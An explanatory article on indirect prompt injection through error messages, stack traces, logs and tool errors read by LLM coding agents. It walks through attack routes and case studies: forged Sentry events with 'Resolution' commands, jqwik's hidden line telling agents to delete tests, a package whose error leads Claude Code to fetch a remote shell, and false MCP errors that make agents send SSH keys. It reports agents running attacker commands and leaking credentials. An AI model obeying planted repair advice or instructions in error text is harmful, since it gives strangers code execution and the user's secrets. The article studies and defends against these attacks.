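# Prompt injection through error messages and stack traces read by LLM agents

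## What agents read when software fails

Prompt injection through error messages is an attack on agents. An agent is a large language model run in a loop, in which it calls tools, reads their results and chooses its next action. Programmers now give agents a lot of repair work, in which the agent runs a program, reads the error, changes the code and tries again. Error records often contain text from outside the program, such as the contents of a web form. An attacker who controls some of that text can word it as a repair step, and an agent that reads the record may carry out the step.

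*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent partly as a system that modifies its environment through its tools. This is the most important part of the definition for security. A chatbot that follows a planted instruction gives bad advice, which a person may or may not act on, whereas an agent runs a command with whatever access to files, passwords and networks its owner has given it.

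### The parts of an error record

When a program fails, it usually prints a stack trace, the list of function calls that were active at that moment. Here is a short one in the programming language Python, from an imaginary shop whose order form expects a number:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "/srv/shop/orders.py", line 42, in place_order
    quantity = parse_quantity(form["quantity"])
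  File "/srv/shop/forms.py", line 17, in parse_quantity
    return int(text)
ValueError: invalid literal for int() with base 10: 'two'
```

Python puts the most recent call last, so programmers tend to start at the bottom.

| Part | In this trace | What a programmer learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Exception type | `ValueError` | The class of fault, here a value that the function cannot accept |
| Message | The rest of the last line | The details of this particular failure |
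| Frames | The entries for `place_order` and `parse_quantity` | The chain of calls that led to the fault |
| File paths and line numbers | `/srv/shop/forms.py`, line 17 | Where to look |
| Source lines | `return int(text)` | The code that was running |

Every word of this error message except "two" comes from the shop's programmers or the people who wrote Python. A customer typed "two" into the form, and Python copied it into the message because whoever fixes the fault will want to know which value caused it.

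Companies that run software for the public seldom leave such traces on the machine where the error occurred. Their programs send logs, traces, metrics and error events, collectively called telemetry, to a monitoring service such as Sentry, which featured in a 2026 attack demonstration. Sentry stores each error with tags, context values, data about the web request, and the events that led up to the failure. For the shop, this metadata might include the software version, the page address, the customer's browser and a record that the customer changed the quantity just before paying. All of this helps with diagnosis, and an agent with access to the service can read it.

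Logs can be too long for a model to process at once, so someone has to decide how much to pass on. Anthropic's guide *Writing effective tools for agents* (September 2025) recommends a search tool that returns the relevant log lines with some surrounding context, rather than the whole log. At the time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, limited tool responses to 25,000 tokens (word fragments) by default, which is enough for hundreds of lines of a stack trace.

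### One turn of debugging

Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to find out why some orders fail and fix the fault. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes what happens next, step by step.

The program that runs the agent sends the model the owner's request and a list of tools. The model generates a tool call, a structured block with an identifier, the name of a tool and its inputs. Here the tool is a command line and the input is a command that runs the shop's tests. The model cannot execute anything itself, so the program reads the tool call and runs the command. The tests fail and print the trace above. The program puts that text into a tool result, the term for whatever a tool returns, whether the call succeeded or failed. It adds the call's identifier, optionally sets the `is_error` field to true, and sends the result to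 the model.

The model now has the request, its tool call and the trace as input, and it generates the next call, perhaps one that opens `forms.py` near line 17. It might then edit the function so that the form rejects written-out numbers, run the tests again and report to the owner once they pass. At its simplest, the agent loop is a few lines of ordinary code that alternate between calling the model and calling a tool.

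In Anthropic's interface, tool results arrive in messages with the role of "user", the same role used for the owner's request. Anthropic notes that other interfaces have a separate role for tools. In either design, the model receives a single sequence of text containing the owner's instruction, the trace and the customer's "two". Labels separate these parts, and developers can train a model to weigh them differently. But the label on a tool result identifies the call that produced the text, and a single result can contain text written by several people. Language models lack the strict boundary between instructions and data that databases offer. A programmer can send a database a query and a customer's input separately, and the database then never executes the input.

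An error can reach the model by two routes, and the `is_error` field covers only one. When the agent's own command fails, the program can use this field to flag the result as an error. But if the agent queries a monitoring service for yesterday's failures, the call succeeds, so the error records it returns are not flagged.

### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which instructions reach a model inside content it reads while doing a task for someone else. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 in *Not What You've Signed Up For* and demonstrated the attack on real applications that fed outside content to a model. The word "indirect" distinguishes it from attacks by the user. Anthropic's *mitigate jailbreaks* page makes the same distinction. In its description of the indirect case, the user is trustworthy and the hostile instructions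 are in third-party material, such as web pages, emails, documents and tool results.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack by its effect, as outside content that influences an agent "beyond the authority granted to that content". The phrase suits errors well because an error does have some authority. The agent should use the shop's trace to decide to open `forms.py` rather than some other file, but the owner has not given permission for a customer's form entry to determine the agent's next command.

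Coding agents have been vulnerable to this kind of attack for years. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, summarised fifteen reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in the first fifteen days of August 2025, on products that included Codex, Claude Code, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot. Every attack began by exposing a model to untrusted content, which Willison noted can get in many ways, including through a pasted-in bug report. Some vendors had fixed the faults, but in what he called an alarming number of cases they had not, even after 90 or 120 days' notice. Error records are another source of untrusted content, and possibly a more persuasive one. Patel and Pai (2026), in *VATS*, propose that errors carry an "implicit authority" that ordinary tool output lacks.

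### How the Model Context Protocol returns failures

Many agents connect to outside tools and data services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, which publishes a list of tools. The agent's program, called the client, fetches the list, passes the model's calls to the server and returns the results to the model. Patel and Pai cite a count of more than 97 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits by April 2026. The current version of the protocol is dated 28 July 2026, according to the project's page on versions.

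The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) defines two ways to report failure. Protocol errors cover faults in the request, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, and come back as a numeric code with a short message. Tool execution errors cover failures in carrying out the call, such as an outside service being down, a date in the wrong format, or an action that a business rule forbids. These come back as normal tool results with `isError` set to true. In the specification's example, the result is a sentence explaining that the departure date is invalid because it must be in the future, followed by the current date.

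Under the specification, clients *should* give tool execution errors to the model "to enable self-correction" and *may* give it protocol errors, which are less likely to lead to a successful recovery. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the documentation for one of the official development kits, goes further and describes a protocol error as a response "the model never sees".

MCP's designers deliberately put more error text in front of models. The June 2025 version of the specification was ambiguous about bad inputs. It classed "invalid arguments" as protocol errors but "invalid input data" as tool execution errors, and servers differed in how they handled them. An accepted proposal, Model Context Protocol's *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors*, classed them all as tool execution errors, which reach the model. The rationale was that a model can use the validation message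 to correct its call and finish the task, which would otherwise fail and require a person to step in.

An MCP server could report an error's cause and remedy as separate coded fields, which the client could check before the model read anything. Servers seem not to do this in practice. *The MCP Failure Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) reports on an audit in which a researcher named Mehan found twelve places in the sampled repositories where server code builds an error. All twelve combined `isError` with text and included no standard codes or machine-readable recovery action, though twelve is a small number. When a call fails, the client can detect the failure, but the model must decide from a few sentences whether to correct an argument, log in, retry, try another tool or ask a person.

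MCP's `isError` flag separates errors from successes, and results can include structured data, so Patel and Pai slightly overstate the problem when they describe MCP as treating both alike, as unstructured text with equal trust. The flag shows only that something went wrong, not who wrote the accompanying text. The specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs, and recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model and that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

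### Repair advice in genuine errors

Many real error messages recommend a fix as well as describing the fault, and quite a few include a command to run. This makes planted instructions harder to handle.

The compiler for the Rust programming language, for example, reports an error if a programmer assigns a second value to a variable that Rust treats as fixed. It adds a help line that suggests the keyword `mut` and shows where to insert it, followed by a command that displays a longer explanation. The package manager npm, which installs JavaScript libraries, stops when packages require incompatible versions of a shared dependency. It prints instructions to resolve the conflict or repeat the command with `--force` or `--legacy-peer-deps`, and a warning that the result may not work.

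On recent versions of Debian Linux, Python's package manager, pip, refuses to install packages into the copy of Python that the operating system depends on. The error message contains advice to install the package through the system's own tool or create a separate environment, with commands for both. It also includes a flag, `--break-system-packages`, that overrides the refusal at the risk of damaging the system. Debian's maintainers supply the advice about their system in a file on the machine, and pip prints it as part of the error. A legitimate error can therefore contain text written by a third party, a command that installs software and a way to override a safety check.

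The convention of suggesting a fix in an error message began with messages for human readers. Google's guide to writing error messages, *Set the right tone*, asks writers to focus on "clearly describing the problem and solution", and one of its examples, for a spreadsheet that will not open, suggests a way to download the file in the meantime. Companies that build tools for agents have since adopted this principle and advocate it more strongly. Anthropic advises developers to "prompt-engineer" their error responses to communicate specific, actionable improvements rather than opaque codes or tracebacks, and observes that these responses can steer agents towards better use of a tool. Its April 2026 documentation on tool calls said more directly that an error should include what went wrong and "what Claude should try next", such as retrying after 60 seconds. IBM's *mcp integration* lists raw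 stack traces among the mistakes of MCP developers and recommends correction hints that a model can act on. Adobe's *return value requirements* asks for plain-language errors that explain, where possible, how to fix the fault.

Anthropic also gives conflicting advice in *Troubleshooting tool use*, in a version from June 2026. The page is for developers who find that Claude refuses to act on a tool result or asks the user to confirm what it contains. According to the page, this happens because the developers have put their own instructions into the result, and Anthropic trains Claude to treat instructions there as potentially untrusted. Developers are advised to move the instructions elsewhere and "keep the tool result to just the data". A developer who follows both pages has to decide whether "retry after 60 seconds" is an instruction or data.

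One could try to reconcile the two by having the agent accept an error's diagnosis but disregard its advice. That works for the shop's trace, which contains no advice. It works less well for the message about the departure date, which is phrased entirely as a statement of fact but still leaves the model only one sensible action, choosing a later date. With npm and pip, the diagnosis alone is of limited use because the fix depends on the names of flags and commands, and the error is often the quickest place to find them.

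To be useful for repairs, an agent has to act on some of the advice in error messages, and often it has only the wording of the error to decide which advice to follow. An agent that ignored all such advice would be hard to attack through error messages but bad at its job, because it would discard the Rust compiler's correct fix and guess at its own, and it would retry a request immediately when the error specified a one-minute wait.

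## How an attacker's text gets into an error record

An attacker can usually put text in an error record without breaking into anything, because programs often copy outside text into their errors and logs, and developers routinely run code that strangers wrote. These routes differ mostly in how much of the record the attacker writes. A customer of the imaginary shop controls only a fragment of the error, while someone who publishes a malicious package can write the whole message, including the advice on how to fix the fault.

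### User input in exception messages

Here the attacker needs only an input that the program might reject, such as a form or a file upload. The shop's customer cannot rewrite the exception type, the stack frames or the source lines, but can influence which fault occurs by choosing what to enter.

Attackers can also put text in the metadata. The software version comes from the shop's settings, but the customer's browser supplies the page address and its own name, and the customer can alter both. Sentry's Python SDK also records the local variables in each stack frame by default, so the contents of the form field can appear there a second time. If the owner asks an agent to explain failed orders, the agent may read all of this when it opens the event.

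Much depends on how the programmer built the message. Suppose the customer enters "two", a line break and "three". (A browser would normally remove the line break from a one-line field, but anyone can send the request without a browser.) Python's standard message shows the line break as a code:

```
ValueError: invalid literal for int() with base 10: 'two\nthree'
```

If the shop's programmer had written a custom message that simply inserted the customer's text, the trace would end differently:

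```
ValueError: Not a quantity: two
three
```

The word "three" is now on its own line, and nothing marks it as something a customer typed. With a longer entry, an attacker could add several lines that look like more output from the shop's program.

### Request headers copied into logs

Every web request carries short labelled fields called headers. The User-Agent header is supposed to name the browser, but the sender can put any text there, and servers commonly log it unchecked. An attacker therefore needs only a server's public address to try to get text into its logs. The request does not have to cause an error or get past the firewall, because firewalls also log the requests they block.

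*The Trifecta* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes such an attack on Gemini Cloud Assist, which summarises logs and answers questions about a customer's systems on Google Cloud. The researchers put instructions in the User-Agent header of a request to a mock victim's Cloud Function, a small program that Google runs on demand, and Google's logging service stored the header. When the researchers then played the victim and asked Gemini to summarise the log entry, the summary included their message and a phishing link. The interface showed the injected instructions only if the user opened a section called "Additional prompt details".

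The log entry was structured data, in which quotation marks and curly brackets show where each field begins and ends. The researchers started their text with the characters that close the User-Agent field and the structure around it, to try to make Gemini treat the rest as an instruction rather than part of the log entry.

A victim could trigger the attack by clicking a button labelled "Explain this log entry" or by asking a general question, such as why an app works for some users and not others. Tenable listed ten Google Cloud services that an attacker could target in this way without logging in. It also outlined a worse attack, in which Gemini would look up the victim's cloud resources and put the details into a link. Tenable wrote that this "should be possible" but did not report doing it.

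According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), the company reported the fault on 19 December 2024, and Google said on 5 March 2025 that it had fixed it. Google stopped rendering hyperlinks in log summaries, so a link now appears as plain text with its address showing. This makes phishing harder but does not stop the header's text from reaching the model, and the advisory describes no other change.

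### What limits a fragment

Truncation limits how much an attacker can write. When Python fails to parse an integer, its error message includes only about the first 200 characters of the input. That is too short for a long imitation of a stack trace, but enough for a sentence of advice and a short command. Python's message for an invalid decimal number has no such limit, and the Apache web server accepts header lines of up to 8,190 bytes by default.

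Escaping replaces characters that have a special meaning with codes, as Python did with the line break. This stops the attacker from starting a new line or making a program that parses the log end a field too early. It offers less protection when a language model reads the log. A parser follows a fixed rule about which quotation marks close a field, whereas a model has only learned the pattern and can get it wrong. Escaping also leaves ordinary words unchanged, so the model can still read an instruction written in plain English.

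Monitoring services group events that seem to share a cause, usually by comparing their stack traces, so an agent may never see the attacker's fragment. If a thousand customers enter a bad quantity, the owner sees one entry with a count of a thousand, and an agent that opens it may receive only one of the messages. An attacker who controls only the message cannot choose which one the agent receives, but can improve the odds by repeating the bad input, or by sending it last if the service displays the most recent event.

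One advantage of a fragment for the attacker is that everything around it is true. An agent that checks the shop's trace against the code will find the right functions on the right lines, which could make the planted words look more reliable than they are.

### Error services that accept events from anyone

A web page that reports its own errors has to send them from the customer's computer, so the page contains the key for the monitoring service, and anyone can copy it. An attacker with that key can send the service an event without causing any fault in the shop.

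The attacker writes almost the whole record, including the exception type, message, frames, tags and context values, and can add a section of repair advice. An invented stack trace can give the event its own entry, so grouping is less of an obstacle. The service stores the event with the shop's real errors, and an agent that asks for unresolved errors through an MCP server receives both.

If an attacker invents a trace whose frames refer to files that do not exist, an agent that looks for those files has a reason to be suspicious. But the attacker can often copy real names from the code that the shop sends to every visitor's browser.

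### Output printed by a dependency

Most programs use libraries written by other people, called dependencies, and a library can print anything while it runs. An attacker has to maintain or take over a library that the victim uses. They then control every character that the library prints, but not the lines that other tools print around it. A coding agent reads this output when it runs the program or its tests. *Protestware for coding agents* (2026) lists other text from dependencies that can reach an agent, including exception messages, deprecation warnings, package descriptions and comments in source files.

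On 25 May 2026, Johannes Link released version 1.10.0 of jqwik, his testing library for Java. During every test run, the new version printed a one-sentence instruction to disregard previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. Immediately afterwards, it twice printed a terminal control code that erases the current line and moves the cursor back to the start.

A developer who ran the tests in a terminal would not see the sentence, because the code made the terminal erase the line. An agent usually captures a command's output as raw text, where the code has no effect and the sentence remains. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) notes that the sentence also remained in build server logs and in the test panels of code editors. The sentence appeared even when no test failed, as in the output that a user posted from a run of one test.

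Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) had already reported that version 0.2.76 of Claude Code did not filter ANSI terminal codes from tool descriptions or tool output. An attacker could therefore use the codes to hide instructions even from a user watching the agent's screen.

*Protestware for coding agents* explains that malware scanners had little to detect in the new version of jqwik. They look for network calls, file changes, disguised text and code that runs during installation, and this version only printed 68 bytes of plain text. Checks on the package's origin did not help either, because the real maintainer had released it in the normal way. Link had not disguised the source code, and the method that prints the sentence is called `printMessageForCodingAgents`. Anyone who read the change could have understood it, but few projects review minor updates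 to a testing library.

Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, noticed the sentence in his build logs on 27 May, after an automated service had proposed the update. He decompiled the package to confirm where the sentence came from, then reported it to the jqwik project and the Claude Code project.

Batllet had been using Claude Code with the Opus 4.7 model. According to his account, as summarised in Crosley's *When the Maintainer Is the Attacker* (2026), Claude Code flagged the sentence the first time it ran the tests, deleted nothing, traced the text to the jqwik package and saved a note for future sessions. This is good evidence that one agent resisted one crude instruction, and Crosley rightly warns against assuming that other agents would do the same. Snyk's answer to whether the injection had worked was "Mostly no". Jacobs's article, *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents*, describes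 the injection in its headline as having "almost worked", but does not mention any agent that obeyed.

The argument that followed was mainly about whether a maintainer may protest in this way. Link had written in November 2025 that generative AI is unethical and that a project is entitled to oppose it, and he called the printed line "openly communicated resistance". Batllet objected to a destructive instruction with no way to opt out, since it would harm the person whose work the agent deleted, but he did not object to the protest itself. HD Moore, chief executive of the security company runZero, described earlier cases of politically motivated destructive code but said that this one "just seems mean", partly because it hid the message and targeted tests that users had written.

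Earlier protests by maintainers had sometimes done direct damage. In 2022 the package node-ipc overwrote files on computers with Russian and Belarusian IP addresses, while other packages only printed anti-war banners. Link's sentence was more like a banner because it could do nothing unless something acted on it, but the banners were meant for people to see.

Link's openness about the behaviour is doubtful. According to Snyk, the release notes did not originally mention it, and he revised them after the complaints. The user guide presents the control code that erases the warning as a courtesy to human readers. Crosley sets out the opposing view, that a warning meant to discourage people would not be hidden from them. The source code was public, which counts in Link's favour, but the control code hid the warning from developers at a terminal, who stood to lose their tests.

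Link told a reporter that he was receiving threats and would not comment further until he had consulted a lawyer. Batllet removed jqwik from his project. Version 1.10.1 of jqwik replaced the instruction to delete with one that tells agents not to use the library and to ignore its test results, and it no longer hides the line by default. As Crosley points out, the new setting only controls whether the line is hidden, so users cannot use it to stop the line from printing. The jqwik user guide now has an "Anti-AI Usage Clause", in which the stated purpose of the line is to discourage agents. Even the milder instruction could lead an agent to ignore a failing test and report a bad repair as finished.

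### Packages built to fail

An attacker can also publish a package that fails on purpose, with code, setup notes and an error message they wrote themselves. They then only need to persuade someone to try it, for instance by linking to it in a job posting or a tutorial. When the victim asks a coding agent to set up the package, the agent reads the attacker's error message.

Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, demonstrated this for 0DIN, a security research network run by Mozilla. They created a repository for an imaginary deployment tool and asked Claude Code to get it running. The attack went as follows:

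1. Claude Code read the setup notes, which listed an installation command and a separate command to initialise the tool.
2. It installed the requirements and tried to use the package, which stopped with an error. The message gave the cause, that the tool was not initialised, and the command that would fix it.
3. Claude Code ran that command as a routine repair.
4. The command started a script that fetched a text record from the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses, and executed the contents.
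5. The contents opened a connection to the attacker's server, which gave the attacker a command line on the developer's machine.

The developer saw two lines of output, one about initialising the platform and one about the environment being ready. The attacker had the same access as the developer, including to any passwords and keys stored in the environment, and could install a way to return later.

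The error in this demonstration was accurate, so checking that it was real would not have protected the developer. The package needed initialising, and the command initialised it. Many legitimate packages fail in the same way on first use.

Code review could not find the harmful command because the repository did not contain it. A reviewer would see setup notes, a package that checks whether someone has initialised it, and a script that appears to fetch a setting. The attacker kept the command in the DNS record and could replace it at any time without changing the repository. They also encoded it so that a scanner would not recognise it in network traffic.

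The script contains a line that executes whatever the DNS record holds. A careful reviewer could object to that line without knowing what the record held, and so could an agent that read the script first. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go a little too far when they describe every file as "individually boring" and say that each passes review. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* reports that 0DIN wants agents to show users what a command will execute, rather than evaluate only the command's wording.

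Hall and Engelbrecht describe a single demonstration and give no success rate. It is also unclear how much the error contributed, because the setup notes contained the same command. An agent that followed the notes in order would have run the command before any error appeared.

### Tools that return false errors

Once a victim connects their agent to an attacker's MCP server, the attacker can return a false error whenever the agent calls one of the server's tools. The attacker controls the full text of each result.

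*Poison everywhere* (Kosman, 2025), from the security company CyberArk, demonstrated this with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description was harmless, but when the agent called it, it returned an error with an instruction to supply the contents of the user's private SSH key, a file that people use to log in to other computers, as a condition of doing the sum. The calculator had no access to the key, so the agent read the file with a different tool and called the calculator again with the key in a spare argument. The calculator then returned the correct answer, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

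In a second demonstration, the MCP tool itself was not malicious. It passed a date to an outside weather service and returned the response. The attacker controlled that service, which sent back a false error rejecting the date and instructing the agent to append the key to the date. The agent did so and received a forecast. Inspecting the tool's code and description would not have revealed the attack, and testing might not have either, because an attacker could make the service behave normally during tests. The false error also had the same form as the example in the MCP specification, where a server rejects a date and the model corrects it.

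Kosman's recommendations included watching for unexpected tool calls right after an error and for tools that ask for sensitive data. He did not report a fix from any vendor. The tools returned text in a way that the protocol allows, so there was no single bug to fix.

An attacker can also imitate a tool error without running a tool. In *Clinejection*, Willison (2026) summarised Adnan Khan's description of an attack on the GitHub repository of Cline, a coding agent. Cline's maintainers ran Claude Code whenever anyone opened an issue, gave it permission to run commands, and included the issue's title in its prompt. Khan's attack used a title that began like a tool error, followed by a requirement to install a helper package. The attacker only needed to be able to open an issue.

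### The routes compared

| Route | What the attacker needs | What they control | Which agent reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input in an exception message | A form or other input that the program may reject | A fragment of the message, and some request data and local variables | An agent investigating failures through logs or a monitoring service |
| Request headers in logs | A public address that accepts requests | A fragment, usually one header field in a log entry | A log assistant, such as Gemini Cloud Assist, or an agent that searches logs |
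| Error service open to anyone | The key in the public web page | Almost the whole event, including the trace and metadata | An agent that fetches errors from the service |
| Output from a dependency | Control of a library that the victim uses | Every line that the library prints, but not the surrounding output | A coding agent that runs the program or its tests |
| Package built to fail | A victim who tries the package | The whole error, the setup notes and the code that the suggested command runs | A coding agent asked to set up the project |
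| False error from a tool | An MCP server that the victim connects, or an outside service that an honest tool calls | The whole error text and its timing | Any agent that calls the tool |

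## The Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare demonstrations of 2026

In June 2026 Tenet Security, an Israeli startup that sells protection against rogue agents, demonstrated an attack it called Agentjacking, in which an attacker uses an open error service to run code on a developer's machine. In August it presented a follow-up, Ghostjacking, which added the monitoring service Datadog and the firewall logs of Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters web traffic. Tenet published figures for both attacks, and the press repeated them but disagreed on what the figures counted.

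### From a public key to a command

Sentry calls the key in a web page the Data Source Name, or DSN. Sentry designed it to be public, since every visitor's browser needs it, and write-only, so its holder can send events but cannot read existing ones. *Emerging threats*, an account of a forged Sentry event by the software company Nutrient, describes the traditional view that the worst anyone could do with such a key was submit more logs.

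Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes something worse. Suppose the imaginary shop's developer has connected a coding agent to Sentry over MCP. Each step of the attack uses a permission that already exists:

| Step | Permission that allows it |
|---|---|
| The attacker copies the key from the shop's website | The page is open to every visitor |
| The attacker sends Sentry a false error event | The key lets its holder submit events |
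| The developer asks the agent to fix the open errors | The agent works for the developer |
| The agent fetches the event through Sentry's MCP server | The developer gave the agent access to the project |
| The agent runs a command it finds in the event | The developer lets the agent use the command line |
| The command downloads and runs the attacker's package | Anyone can download a published package, and the command has all the developer's rights |

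The attack relied heavily on Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, lists and code. Tenet's researchers used it in the false event's error message and in the names of its context values, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. When Sentry's MCP server returned the event, the planted sections looked the same as the server's own template. One of them, headed "Resolution", recommended a command that used npx, a tool that fetches a package from the public npm registry and runs it at once.

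Sentry's MCP server only retrieves errors and cannot run anything on the developer's machine. The agent ran the command with a different tool, as in CyberArk's calculator demonstration. Tenet controlled the package used in its tests. An attacker's package could have collected cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

Tenet calls this sequence the "Authorized Intent Chain" because someone has allowed every action in it. The developer let the agent read Sentry to learn about faults and use the command line to repair them, but nobody agreed to let a stranger with the public key choose the commands.

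Tenet's further claim that the attack is invisible to every security control is too strong. Products that look for stolen passwords or known malware would detect little, but a company can restrict which addresses an agent may contact or require approval for new commands. Tenet recommended both in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports Tenet's advice that denying outbound network access by default "alone stops the attacker's download and the data leak".

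### What the figures count

Tenet found 2,388 "exposed" organisations, meaning those with a valid key that would accept a false event. Hyrax's *Agentjacking is operational* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells code review, explains that Tenet found them by searching indexes of websites and public code, and that 71 of them had sites among the million most popular. Any website that reports browser errors to Sentry has such a key, so the figure probably depends more on how far Tenet searched than on how many companies are at risk. A company is at risk if it also has an agent that reads Sentry and can run commands, which a search for keys cannot detect.

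The second figure is "more than 100", and accounts differ on what it counts. Tenet's post counts agents that acted on injected errors in controlled testing, while Hackread's *Agentjacking* and TechSpective (2026) count organisations whose agents did so. One organisation can run many agents, so Tenet's wording could describe far fewer organisations. Vaughan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, writes that the attack exposed credentials at more than 100 organisations, whereas Tenet's post puts credentials "within an attacker's reach". Accounts of the largest organisation also differ. Hackread describes a Fortune 100 technology company worth about $250 billion, but Hyrax describes a Fortune 500 company whose parent is worth that amount.

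It is also unclear whether these organisations agreed to take part. Pinggy, another software vendor, says they consented. Infosecurity Magazine calls them "real-world targets", and Tenet's own phrase, "controlled testing", could mean that the organisations gave permission or only that Tenet controlled the package.

The third figure, an 85% success rate, most needs a denominator. Hyrax's headline puts it next to the 2,388 organisations, but it cannot be a share of them, because that would be about 2,030 organisations and Tenet reported little more than 100 cases of an agent running its code. The 85% is most likely the share of trials in which an agent received the false event and ran the command. If the 100 or so cases were the successes, there were roughly 118 trials, but Tenet could also have measured the rate in separate laboratory runs. Infosecurity Magazine, Hyrax and The Next Web's *Agentjacking*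 all repeat the 85% without giving the number of trials, the model versions or a rate for each agent.

To calculate such a rate, Tenet must have been able to observe the failures, either in its own laboratory or with the organisations' help. The package can report back when an agent runs it, but Tenet would receive no signal from an agent that read the event and refused, or that never opened it. Pinggy says that in most of the failures, the agent asked for confirmation before running an unfamiliar package. If so, the 15% failure rate is weak evidence that the models recognised an attack, because an ordinary approval setting may have stopped the command.

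Tenet tested Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex on several operating systems and in automated build pipelines. The agents ran the command even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. This result is arguably more useful than the 85% figure, since many developers would try that defence first. The accounts give no count for this result either.

Tenet has a commercial interest in these results because it sells protection for agents, and it concludes that the only place left to catch the attack is "at the agent's runtime". It also released a free tool, Agent-JackStop, to harden Cursor and Claude Code. An independent test would therefore be useful, but the press accounts repeat Tenet's numbers and do not report one, so the 85% figure is Tenet's own claim. The attack itself is plausible, because each step is simple and 0DIN had separately led Claude Code to run a harmful command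 from an error message.

### A forged event on a production system

On 3 June 2026, six days before the date on Tenet's post, Nutrient's error-monitoring channel began to show unfamiliar alerts. They appeared to come from a fault in Sentry's profiler, which measures a program's performance. Each contained a "Resolution" section with an npx command, and a transcript of a diagnostic supposedly run three days earlier. The alerts also included an instruction to run the diagnostic again before attempting any repair, on the grounds that the earlier result was out of date.

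The event's tags seem to have been written for an agent. The attacker worded them like permission settings and wrote that the agent could use npx, did not need to search or change the code, and should run the tool first. The tags could not grant permissions, but a model might have treated them as if they did. The attacker also put a table with the same advice into a context field. Sentry rejected the field, but its text was still included with the event.

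An engineer searched the web for the package and found nothing, which he thought odd for an error that was supposedly 16 hours old. He asked his coding agent to investigate. The agent refused to run the command and flagged the package as a suspicious imitation, with a name one letter different from a name Sentry uses. Nutrient's security team examined the package without running it and confirmed that it was malicious.

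The package did nothing harmful when installed, so a scanner that looked only for installation scripts would have missed it. When someone ran its command, it printed a reassuring report and sent an outside server all the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys. It also checked whether it was running under Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot or another coding tool.

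This case independently supports the first half of Tenet's account. A stranger got a complete set of false repair instructions into a company's alerts without breaking into Sentry or the company. The case does not support the second half, because the agent refused. One refusal is still consistent with an 85% success rate, particularly as the engineer already had doubts and had drawn the agent's attention to the command. Nutrient does not name the agent or the model.

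Nobody has publicly established who sent the event. The package labelled its outgoing traffic as a responsible-disclosure scan by Tenet, but Nutrient considers the label fake and meant to mislead anyone who inspected the traffic. The event closely resembled Tenet's test, including the "Resolution" heading and a command with a "diagnose" option, and it arrived before Tenet had published anything. This does not prove a connection, and the package copied every environment variable, which is a lot for a test to collect. Still, the resemblance and timing make it hard to classify the event confidently as a criminal attack.

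Whoever was responsible used more than one package. Nutrient found two package names, and OSV's *MAL-2026-5563* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, describes a third, dated 11 June. The third also imitated Sentry's profiler and sent the environment variables to the same domain. Neither Nutrient nor the OSV entry identifies an agent that ran any of the packages.

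### Sentry's response

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. According to Hyrax, Sentry's leadership acknowledged the issue the same day but declined to fix it at the root, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry also added a filter that blocks one string, the text Tenet had used in its test. A second post, Hyrax (2026), adds that Sentry pointed to middleware run by model vendors, which can inspect a model's inputs and outputs. These accounts draw on Tenet's disclosure, so they give Sentry's reasoning only briefly and at second hand.

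Sentry has a good case that false events are hard to block on arrival. They carry the same public key as real crash reports. Sentry could require a digital signature on each event, but the browser would need a secret to sign it, and an attacker could copy that secret along with the key. Sentry could accept events only from the shop's own domain, but as Nutrient points out, an attacker can submit events from a script outside the browser. Filtering events by their wording is also hard, because genuine errors, such as those from npm and pip, contain commands too. Pinggy attributes this last argument to Sentry.

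Nutrient largely agrees, although it was the target of a forged event. It describes the problem as a limit of all monitoring that relies on customers' browsers and says no single vendor setting would eliminate it. Customer support systems and issue trackers also have to accept text from strangers.

The case against Sentry is about how it handles an event after accepting it. Sentry wrote the MCP server and its template, so it can decide how a stranger's text looks to an agent. It could label the message as unverified, or stop a heading inside the message from looking like one of Sentry's own sections. A model might still obey the text, but Tenet's event depended on that resemblance, and Sentry could remove the resemblance without having to detect false events. The filter for one string is much less effective, because an attacker can avoid it by rewording the advice, and anyone who had not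 copied Tenet's test text would never have triggered it.

VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* notes that Sentry's page describes the MCP server as designed for coding agents with a human in the loop. A developer who reads each command before approving it might notice a strange package name, as Nutrient's engineer did. But an agent in an automated pipeline may have nobody to approve its commands, and Hyrax reports that Tenet's command also ran in one, through a sandboxed Codex agent. Sentry is right that it cannot keep false events out, but its MCP server should not let them pass for Sentry's own advice.

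### Blocked requests and public Datadog keys

Tenet presented Ghostjacking on 9 August 2026 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. In the Cloudflare version, the attacker sends a website a request that contains planted instructions and is malicious enough for Cloudflare's firewall to block. The firewall logs the blocked request word for word. When an analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads the instructions as though they were a finding.

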